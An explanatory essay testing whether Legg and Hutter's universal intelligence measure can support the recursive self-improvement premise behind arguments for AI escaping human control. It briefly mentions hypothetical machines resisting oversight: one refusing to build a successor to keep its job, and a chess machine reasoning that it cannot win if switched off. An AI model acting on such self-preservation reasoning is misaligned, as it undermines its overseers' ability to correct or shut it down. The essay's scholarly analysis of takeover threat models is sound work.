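# Intelligence measures that separate agent from environment, and the premise of recursive self-improvement

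## The self-improvement premise and four questions for a measure

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a more intelligent version of itself, or a more intelligent successor, which then does the same. Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this process to explain how machines could move from roughly human ability to a level at which people no longer control them. The self-improvement premise, which these arguments require, is that a sufficiently intelligent system can start this process.

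Testing the premise requires knowing what "more intelligent" means for a machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formal measure that scores any machine by, roughly, the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. The framework places the machine outside the world it acts in, so nothing in that world can affect its code. Self-improvement, however, consists of changing code and building new machines. It is far from obvious that such a measure can describe this process, and finding out requires a more exact version of the premise than the one above.

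### From Good's machine to Chalmers's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the premise its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

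Good considered two routes to better machines. On the main one, ultraintelligent machines design all later machines. Each new machine is a successor, meaning a distinct system that an earlier system designs, builds or trains. Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself little by little, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. On this second route, the machine alters itself instead of producing a successor. When a system's own actions change its program, the change is called self-modification. A system, its later versions and its successors together form a lineage.

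In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses AI to mean artificial intelligence of at least average human level, AI+ to mean artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, to mean a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle.

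His argument that AI will arrive relies on the prospect of emulating a human brain, and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His argument for AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, meaning ways of making AI that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm is probably such a method, but it is not obvious that biological reproduction is. Only the step from AI+ to AI++ involves machines that improve machines, and it goes as follows.

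Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator, human or artificial. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and count one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if the difference is at least δ. For each n ≥ 1, let AIₙ₊₁ be a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. If there is AI+, then by definition there is an AI₁. If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will at some point be AI++. It follows by induction that if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

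Nearly all of this is definition. The one substantial claim in the inductive step is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. This claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he repeats that his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and he regrets that none of the commentators focused on it.

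His formal version of the thesis is easy to put into figures. Let G(x) be the score of a system x on some capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x has the capacity to create. The thesis holds in a lineage if, whenever system a outscores system b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose that people score 100 and can create a machine that scores 110. That machine scores 1.1 times as much as people do, so if the thesis is true, the best machine it can create scores at least 121 (1.1 × 110). The next can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on. Suppose instead that the machine that scores 110 can create nothing better than 115.5. It can still create something more intelligent than itself, but G has risen by 10% and G′ by only 5%, so the thesis is false.

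### Steady gains and shrinking gains

The example shows that the everyday wording of the premise is much weaker than what Chalmers needs. "Each system makes a better one, and this repeats" is true of all three series below, which start from a score of 100.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) |
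|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With steady gains, the tenth generation reaches about 2.6 times the starting level, and the forty-ninth passes a hundred times. If the gains halve each generation, every machine is still better than the last, but the level never rises above about 1.21 times the start. On a scale where people score 100, that is a somewhat cleverer machine and not an explosion. The last column has no ceiling, so an explosion is possible in principle, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. An observer who had seen only two generations could not tell the last two columns apart.

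Chalmers discusses the halving series as a case of diminishing returns and thinks it is perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the same point in objecting to the argument's logic, arguing that increases that shrink exponentially reach a limit. Chalmers answers that the definitions exclude such a series because every step has to be at least δ. He is right about the logic, but someone still has to show that machines will keep making steps of that size, and only the proportionality thesis gives a reason to expect it.

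The evidence for the thesis is thin. Chalmers observes that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person's leads to nothing of importance. He adds that designers need not improve a design in small steps, because they can foresee a promising design quite different from the current one and move directly to it. Both points give some reason to think a sudden halt less likely, but neither shows proportionality. The computers that resulted from Turing's work were useful without being more intelligent than he was, so the example compares the value of what two people produce, whereas the thesis concerns how intelligent the products are relative to their makers.

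A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley shows how much the argument depends on the proportionality thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. Chalmers suggests that the parody probably fails because it lacks proportionality. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the brain's capacity may impose diminishing returns in any case. A believer in the intelligence explosion can reply that machine design differs from teaching in these respects. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Good's definition.

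In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall separates a still weaker claim from the premise. He supposes that human intelligence is enough, given time, to create an artificial intellect equal to a human. That intellect could then create its own equal. This does not imply unbounded improvement, because a lineage with scores of 100, 100, 100 and so on fits the supposition. Concluding that improvement is unbounded requires assuming what Hall calls universality, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Whether human intelligence reaches that level is a separate question.

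Hall takes the case against universality seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. Learning programs up to 2007 had all stalled, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to open-ended learning. Many researchers concluded from this record that a machine which improves itself without bound is a "bootstrap fallacy". There is also a theoretical argument that a learner needs some built-in bias towards certain kinds of pattern to learn quickly, and that a stronger bias narrows what it can learn.

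Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, chiefly because he sees no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old and gets stuck in a way of thinking, but the community replaces its members and its paradigms. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. This is a good reply to the claim that every learner must stall, but it supports something different from Chalmers's series. The visible growth in science has been in a community's stock of knowledge and instruments, so a measure that scores individual machines might show no growth even while the community advanced quickly. Hall infers that any takeoff would be slower than many had imagined, because it would need many machines at the level of research scientists.

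Hall calculates that ten years of hardware progress at the historical rate would make a human-level program a thousand times faster, able to read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He finds it hard not to regard such a machine as more powerful than a human, but he treats speed separately from the question of whether there is a bound on what the machine can learn. Chalmers likewise stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, although in his reply he grants the commentator Marcus Hutter that the boundary between the two is hard to draw. With speedups as large as Hall's, where that boundary is drawn could by itself determine whether a lineage counts as growing.

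### Why anyone would want a formal measure

All the figures so far require that a score exists. Chalmers openly assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to arbitrary systems, and he notes that one may doubt whether there is such a measure. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical study of the idea, also begins with the quantity to be measured. In its account, a singularity hypothesis must specify this quantity before claiming that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

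Vagueness about the quantity does more harm when the premise is used to argue that AI is dangerous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on some reading of "intelligence", but argue that the readings differ, which makes the argument invalid.

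Müller and Cannon hold that the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis use "intelligence" in different senses. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a goal that someone else has set. They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. On their view, a machine with only the soldier's kind of intelligence, like a chess program that represents nothing beyond its board, is no threat to humanity. A machine with the general's kind can reflect on its task, and they see no reason why it would not reflect on its goals too.

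This last step is disputable. A chess machine that works out that it cannot win if it is switched off is considering a wider range of means to winning, but this gives it no reason to ask whether winning is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon regard any line between these two kinds of thought as arbitrary. A defender of the risk argument would draw the line where calculation in the service of a fixed goal ends, and would say that a machine can calculate very widely without crossing it.

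A formal measure cannot settle that dispute, but using the same score in both premises prevents anyone from shifting between senses of intelligence. Each premise must then be true of that score. Müller and Cannon expect one of them to fail once the sense is fixed. They class Legg and Hutter's informal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", with the instrumental sense, and they grant the orthogonality thesis in that sense. The argument still has to show the other premise's claim about growth, that instrumental intelligence, as measured by a particular formula, would increase from one generation of machines to the next.

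Legg and Hutter wanted such a formula because machines can differ from humans, and from each other, in body, senses, speed and surroundings, so no test made for humans will suit them all. An IQ score also places a person relative to a population. In a population of machines that kept improving, the average machine would always score 100, so the scores would not show the improvement. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale, which a theory of growth also needs.

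### Agents, environments, programs and policies

Legg and Hutter's measure uses a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. The agent is the system being measured, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The two take turns. The agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation, which is what the agent perceives, and a reward, which is a number representing how well things are going. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because an arbitrary machine cannot be relied on to understand instructions, and people who test animals such as rats use food for the same reason. They accept the known drawback that a low score may mean the agent failed at the task or merely failed to discover what the task was.

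A small example is an agent with two buttons in an environment that consists of a lamp and a counter. At each step the agent presses left or right, the lamp shows red or green, and the counter gives a reward of 1 or 0. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. Each step has eight possible outcomes (two buttons, two colours, two rewards), so there are 512 possible histories of three steps.

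A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. "Press left if the lamp last showed green, otherwise right" is a policy. A program is the code that computes the policy, and different programs can compute the same one. One program might compare the colour with the word "green", while another looks the colour up in a stored table of two rows. The two programs are indistinguishable from outside, but deleting a row of the table would break only the second.

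In this framework, an agent can learn without changing its program. Suppose the agent tries both buttons for a hundred steps and then keeps pressing whichever has given more reward. It behaves differently from step 101 and may receive much more reward, so people would ordinarily say it has improved. But the same code has applied the same rule throughout, and only the history has grown. A policy covers the agent's entire life in advance, including its learning. Self-modification is different because it replaces the code that would have run at step 101.

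In the dualistic framing, agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions, observations and rewards. The environment can send the agent unexpected or misleading observations, or give it no reward, but it cannot change the agent's program, because none of these signals can modify it. The agent cannot change its own program by acting either, because its actions affect only the environment and the program is not in the environment. A thought experiment in Chalmers's reply illustrates this arrangement, although he devised it for a different purpose. Creatures live in a simulated world, while the computation that does their thinking runs separately from the simulation. If they opened their own heads, they would find no brain that drives their behaviour. Chalmers calls this process dualism. No injury, drug or surgery inside their world would change how these creatures think.

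Real AI systems are part of the environment they act in. Their code and learned parameters are stored on physical machines, in files that an engineer, an intruder or the system itself might overwrite. An agent is embedded when the environment it acts in also stores its program, runs it and can alter it. Both of Good's routes assume something similar. A machine that fits itself with new equipment needs access to its own parts, and a machine that builds a successor adds a second agent to the world and chooses that agent's program.

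### Four questions

The four questions below are for judging whether a measure can support the self-improvement premise. They are inferred from the arguments above, not taken from a published source, and someone who reconstructed the premise differently might add to them or drop one.

The change question comes from Good's two routes. *Can the measure represent a system whose program changes, whether by the system's own act or from outside?* Outside changes count because human engineers start the lineage and may keep working on it. A measure that scores only permanently fixed policies might still pass if a rewritten machine can be described as such a policy. But the description would have to show that the machine was rewritten, and not treat the rewriting as more learning.

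"More intelligent than its creator" compares two systems, so the comparison question is *does the measure score the earlier and the later system separately?* Suppose a machine earns a reward of 0.4 per step for a thousand steps, rewrites its program, and earns 0.8 per step for the next thousand. Its lifetime score, which counts everything a policy earns, is 1,200. A machine that never changes and earns 0.6 per step throughout also scores 1,200. Period scores, which count what a policy earns between two points in its life, distinguish the two machines. The first scores 400 and then 800, while the second scores 600 in both periods. But the new program may not have caused the rise from 400 to 800. The second thousand steps may have been easier, or the machine may have learned more about its environment.

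The growth question concerns the shape of the scale: *do real improvements raise the score, and does the score leave room for more?* Chalmers writes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The steady lineage in the table illustrates this, with scores s of 100, 259 and 11,739 at generations 0, 10 and 50. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2.00, 2.41 and 4.07. The score still rises without limit, but the percentage gains shrink from one generation to the next, so the proportionality thesis no longer holds. If s is replaced by s/(s + 100), the scores become 0.50, 0.72 and 0.99, with a ceiling at 1. All three scales rank the machines in the same order, but the machines satisfy the proportionality thesis only on the original scale. Chalmers's remedy is to admit only measures that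 agree well enough with intuitive ones. That is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but it gives up part of the purpose of a formal measure, and a proponent of such a measure needs to explain why its units are the right ones. The explanation also has to cover speed, given the difference a factor of a thousand can make.

The link question applies the proportionality thesis to a particular score. *Does a higher score imply a greater ability to make better successors?* In Chalmers's notation, the question is whether G′ rises when G does, and by how much. Chess ratings do well on the other questions but fail this one. Engineers can rewrite a chess program, rate the old and new versions separately, and see the rating climb for years. But even the best chess program cannot write a chess program of any strength, so G′ is zero at every rating. A measure's definition determines whether it passes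 the change and comparison questions. The link also depends on which machines are possible and what they can build, so someone has to establish it by proof or observation for the machines in question.

A measure that fails the link question could still be of some use. Chalmers gives a version of his argument that replaces "intelligence" with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, and the argument requires only that it reach any given level once G is high enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular reasoning ability. A formal intelligence score could serve as H and describe what an explosion would bring, while programming or research ability served as G and drove the growth. The premise would then depend on measuring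 G, and on evidence that G and H rise together in machines as well as in people.

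## Check what the Legg–Hutter measure scores

The Legg–Hutter measure gives an agent a single number, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). To apply the four questions to the measure, we need to know exactly what goes into that number. The formula is short enough to build up piece by piece.

### From two coins to a formula

In the formula, an agent π is a probability distribution over its next action, given the history so far. A policy that picks one definite action for each history, like the rule for the lamp and buttons, gives that action probability 1. An environment μ is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action.

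Legg and Hutter illustrate both with a "Two Coins Game". In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, which counts as a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. If the coins are fair, zero, one and two heads have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so μ gives "one head, reward 1" a probability of 1/2 after a guess of one, and "two heads, reward 1" a probability of 1/4 after a guess of two. The expected reward per round is 0.5 for an agent that always guesses one and 0.33 for an agent that guesses at random.

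Biased coins change the best guess. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing two earns 0.81 per round, compared with 0.18 for always guessing one. An agent that counts heads and switches its guess when the coins look biased will do well with either pair. It is still a single π, because its guess depends only on the history.

An endless game of this kind breaks the measure's rule that no environment may give more than 1 in total reward. One way to fix this is to make the reward for a correct guess 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A player who never missed would then collect 1, and the agent that always guesses one would have an expected total of 0.5. This expected total is the agent's value in the environment, V(π, μ).

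The more common way to keep total reward finite is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay. With a factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. An agent that maximised this sum would plan only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the horizon, some tasks need a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence without an adjustable factor, so they instead limited the total reward an environment can give.

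The measure counts only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate. These can involve chance, as a coin toss does, because its probabilities are easy to calculate. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and point out that intelligence tests already reward it. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although it is the next value of the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4.

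Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity exact. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine, a universal computer whose choice affects the scores. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string generally has no short program. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and take the complexity of each one's number. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves it. An environment that needs 20 bits counts for 1/1,024 as much as one that needs 10. The measure is the weighted sum of the agent's values,

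Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ runs over all computable environments that pay out at most 1.

Simple environments dominate this sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low score, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. But an environment with a small weight can also be trivially easy, for example if it has intricate observations but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

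Legg and Hutter try the measure on a series of simple agents. The first acts at random. The second records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and usually takes the best action. The third keeps statistics on the last two rounds, so it can discover that alternating between two actions brings more reward. The fourth also looks two rewards ahead. In a small playground environment, it gives up the reward for resting at the foot of a slide so that it can climb up and slide down, which brings about five times as much reward over the two steps. Each agent generally does better than the one before, so the scores rise in that order.

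This is encouraging for the comparison question, because if engineers replaced each of these agents with the next, Υ would score every version separately and the scores would reflect every improvement. A problem arises when a running machine replaces itself with the next version.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent that maximises Υ. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) traces it to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s on predicting binary sequences. Solomonoff's predictor could not influence what it predicted, much as an astronomer cannot influence the planets. In the late 1990s, Hutter combined Solomonoff's model with sequential decision theory to produce an agent that acts.

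At each step, AIXI starts with the weights of the environments and adjusts them according to how well each environment fits the history. It then uses the adjusted weights to calculate the probability of every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) express this more compactly by merging all the environments into one weighted mixture and defining AIXI as a policy that is optimal in that mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same definition. Since Υ(π) is the value of π in this mixture, AIXI has the highest score by definition.

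Two environments are enough to show the calculation. Each lasts two steps and has two buttons, left and right. Environment A has weight 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.5 for each press of left. Environment B has weight 0.25 and gives a reward of 0.5 for each press of right. The best policy presses left first. If the agent gets a reward, it is in A and presses left again. Otherwise, it is in B and switches to right. This policy earns a total reward of 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Pressing right first and then adapting scores only 0.5, as does always pressing left.

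No policy earns the maximum reward in both A and B. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment either, and is best only on the weighted average. It calculates that average over all computable environments, which no actual computer can do.

### What the formula leaves out

Υ takes only a policy as its input, so two programs that compute the same policy get the same score, however different their code.

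Legg and Hutter deliberately score a machine without regard to how it works inside. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that passes a conversation test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and he denied that it would be intelligent. They reply that a machine with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. R. R. Gudwin, whom they quote, disagrees and wants to examine a system's structures, processes and algorithms. Legg and Hutter's reply is a strong one for comparing finished machines, but ignoring the code is a drawback when studying self-modification, because the code is what changes.

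The dualistic framing also gives the environment no access to the program, so no environment can contain an intruder who breaks into one program but not into another that behaves identically. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without being inside the game. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists the agent's inability to modify itself among the framework's unrealistic assumptions, along with perfect memory and giant computing resources. The formula also ignores how much computation a policy needs, so a policy gets the same score whether its program takes a second or a century to choose an action.

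Even the agent's destruction appears only as lost reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" each time. The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, and the questioner then shoots the player. Legg and Hutter use the example to show that the intelligent choice is not always the successful one. Their formula has no term for the agent's body, but it can represent the shooting by setting all later rewards to zero. The agent's policy, π, still assigns actions to histories in which the player is dead.

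*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for agents that maximise value, this treatment is equivalent to one in which the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1 and the missing share is the chance of death. Rewards can therefore represent total destruction reasonably well, but partial damage is harder to represent. A machine that loses half its code in an accident may keep acting, but differently. An environment can garble an agent's actions after the agent has chosen them, as a faulty motor would, but it cannot change which actions the agent chooses.

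### A self-rewriting program as a single policy

The Legg–Hutter measure, Υ, applies to a program that rewrites itself because such a program still computes one policy. For example, a program might run its original code for 1,000 steps, write new code based on what it has learned, and run the new code from then on. For any history of fewer than 1,000 steps, the original code determines the next action. For a history of 1,000 steps or more, the first 1,000 steps determine the new code, which determines the next action. Every history therefore determines an action, which is all a policy requires. If the program rewrites itself many times, or makes random choices while doing so, the same reasoning gives a probability distribution over actions, which the definition of an agent allows.

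Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, interpret scores in a way that suits this defence. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a large language model's architecture together with its training algorithm, not the trained model. The two should be compared by their average cumulative score over a lifetime. A trained model should be compared only with an AIXI that has received the same training data. On this reading, the changes that training makes to a model's parameters happen within the lifetime of one agent. The defender treats a machine's changes to its own code in the same way.

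The defence works for changes that follow from the history, but changes made from outside often don't follow from it. Suppose an engineer installs better code at step 1,001 in one environment, nobody does in another, and the machine's history up to then is the same in both. The machine then acts differently after the same history. Υ requires a single π for all environments, so it cannot describe this machine. The engineer could send advice through the observations, and π could respond to it, but that would be teaching, not reprogramming. Counting the engineer as part of the agent does not help much, because the score would then belong to the pair. The change question also covers outside changes, and the answer is no for most of what engineers do to the code.

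The defence shows that Υ assigns a number when a machine changes itself. We can easily test whether that number reflects the change by using two environments, weighted 0.5 and 0.25, and three programs that each run for 2,000 steps.

In each environment, the *rewriter* earns a total of 0.1 in the first half of its life, rewrites itself, and earns 0.4 in the second half. Its value is 0.5 in both environments, so its lifetime score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. The *steady program* never changes and earns 0.25 in each half, which also gives a value of 0.5 and a lifetime score of 0.375. The *learner* responds to every history exactly as the rewriter does, so it also scores 0.375, but its code contains both ways of acting from the start and it switches from one to the other at the midpoint. The lifetime scores therefore don't show whether a program improved or rewrote itself.

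### Scores for parts of a life

Period scores recover some of this. Each is the same weighted sum as Υ but counts only the rewards from certain steps. The rewriter's score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.075 for the first half and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3 for the second.

| Program | First half | Second half | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Steady program | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
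| Learner | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.375 |

The period scores show the rewriter's fourfold rise and no rise for the steady program, but the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't include period scores. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the measure's definition, in which an agent's intelligence is its value counted from the first time step.

Legg and Hutter score whole lives because they see intelligence as the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little and makes mistakes an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it in the very long run may require only patience. On this view, a rise from 0.075 to 0.3 shows one level of intelligence over time.

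That is a sensible view of a child, but it is awkward for the self-improvement premise, because it means the rewriter was never less intelligent than it is now. Counting its later version as more intelligent requires departing from the definition and using period scores.

Scoring by period also picks up ordinary learning. The learner has the same policy as the rewriter, so no score that depends only on the policy can separate them, however short the periods are. Legg and Hutter describe a similar rise in reward, in an example without the cap on total reward. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps the explorer has 36 against about 90, and it needs roughly 640 steps to draw level. Its reward per step has risen fivefold, but that is no reason to infer that it rewrote its code. Period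 scores therefore can't provide what the change question requires, which is a description that shows the rewriting and does not treat it as more learning.

The cap on total reward also makes scores from different periods hard to compare. In the coin game with rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent that always guesses 1 has an expected reward of 0.484 in the first five rounds and 0.015 in the next five. It plays equally well in both periods, but less reward is available in the second. Because total reward can never exceed 1, an environment cannot keep giving reward at the same rate forever. A falling period score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has got worse, and a large improvement may raise the score only slightly.

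Leike and Hutter avoid this by discounting rewards and dividing the expected reward by the discount weight that remains. In the coin game, the agent that always guesses one then has a value of 0.5 from any round onward. The correction is simple because they use the same discount in every environment. Under Legg and Hutter's cap, the reward still available differs between environments, and someone would have to define it for each.

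Discounting also gives little weight to late improvements. Leike and Hutter prove that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their lifetime values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that remains after step k. With a factor of 0.95 per step, about 0.6% remains after 100 steps, so a machine that turned itself into a superb problem solver at step 101 could add at most about 0.006 to a lifetime score that runs from 0 to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent can do well on such a measure just by memorising what AIXI would do for enough opening steps. Legg and Hutter's cap penalises late improvement less in some environments. For example, if an environment gives a single reward of 1 for the right answer, whenever it comes, a machine that becomes able to find the answer at step 10,000 still receives the full reward.

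Measuring the effect of the rewriting requires holding the history fixed and varying the code. Leike and Hutter's definition gives a policy a value from any history onward, so we can compare what the old code would earn after step 1,000 with what the new code earns from the same point. Suppose the rewriter's old code would have gone on earning 0.1 per half in each environment. Its second half would have scored 0.075, so the rewriting added 0.225. If the old code would have reached 0.4 anyway through learning, the rewriting added nothing. The actual period scores are 0.075 and 0.3 in both cases.

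This comparison answers the comparison question only if we can supply the old and new code as two separate policies. The rewriter's own policy specifies what the machine does after the change, but not what it would have done without it. Extracting the old policy requires inspecting the machine's code. Because the original code included the instruction to rewrite, someone must also remove that instruction and decide what the rest of the program would do without it. A gain of 0.225 also doesn't help answer the link question, since all of it might have come from getting better at guessing coins.

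## Check whether the score registers speed and leaves room for growth

Scoring the old and new code separately still leaves open whether real improvements raise Υ and whether Υ can keep rising. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) applied his own measure to the premise. He agrees with most of Chalmers's argument, but thinks Chalmers avoided saying what intelligence is and therefore what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter considers Υ the most suitable definition for this purpose, although its first consequence is awkward for the premise.

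### The upper limit

Υ lies between 0 and 1, and no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter writes that "at face value" this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter begins with a world that contains only tic-tac-toe games. Programs can easily learn perfect strategies there by playing themselves, so machines could become a million times faster without becoming more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is too large to carry out. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. He thinks the same holds for Υ, because AIXI is uncomputable and real machines can only approach its score.

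Under a limit of this kind, scores can't keep growing by a fixed proportion forever. A lineage that started at 0.1 and gained 10% per generation would have to pass 1 in the twenty-fifth generation. But Chalmers's conclusion needs only AI++, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose AIXI scores 0.8 and a mouse scores 0.1. If the most intelligent human scores 0.3, AI++ has to score 0.5, which is possible. If the human scores 0.6, AI++ would have to score 1.1, which is above the limit.

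Nobody knows where people stand on the Υ scale. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Hutter doubts that people are near the top. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us, though he cannot rule it out. His argument is about intelligence in the everyday sense, so it gives little indication of how much of the range of Υ lies above human scores.

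The weights also make late progress look small. An environment that takes 40 bits to describe has a weight of about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so mastering it adds less than a trillionth to the score. A machine that already did well in the simplest environments could learn much more while its Υ barely rose.

### Rescaling the score

Changing the units might remove the limit. Hutter supposes that the perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1, and that the best program available at each time t before 1 has an intelligence of t. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new score grows without limit as t approaches 1, which is a mathematical singularity, but the programs and their moves are unchanged.

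Hutter thinks this explosion would probably not be accompanied by a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible. On that scale, adding 0.001 always makes a program a tiny bit more intelligent, and the perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. He is appealing to intuition here, and he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

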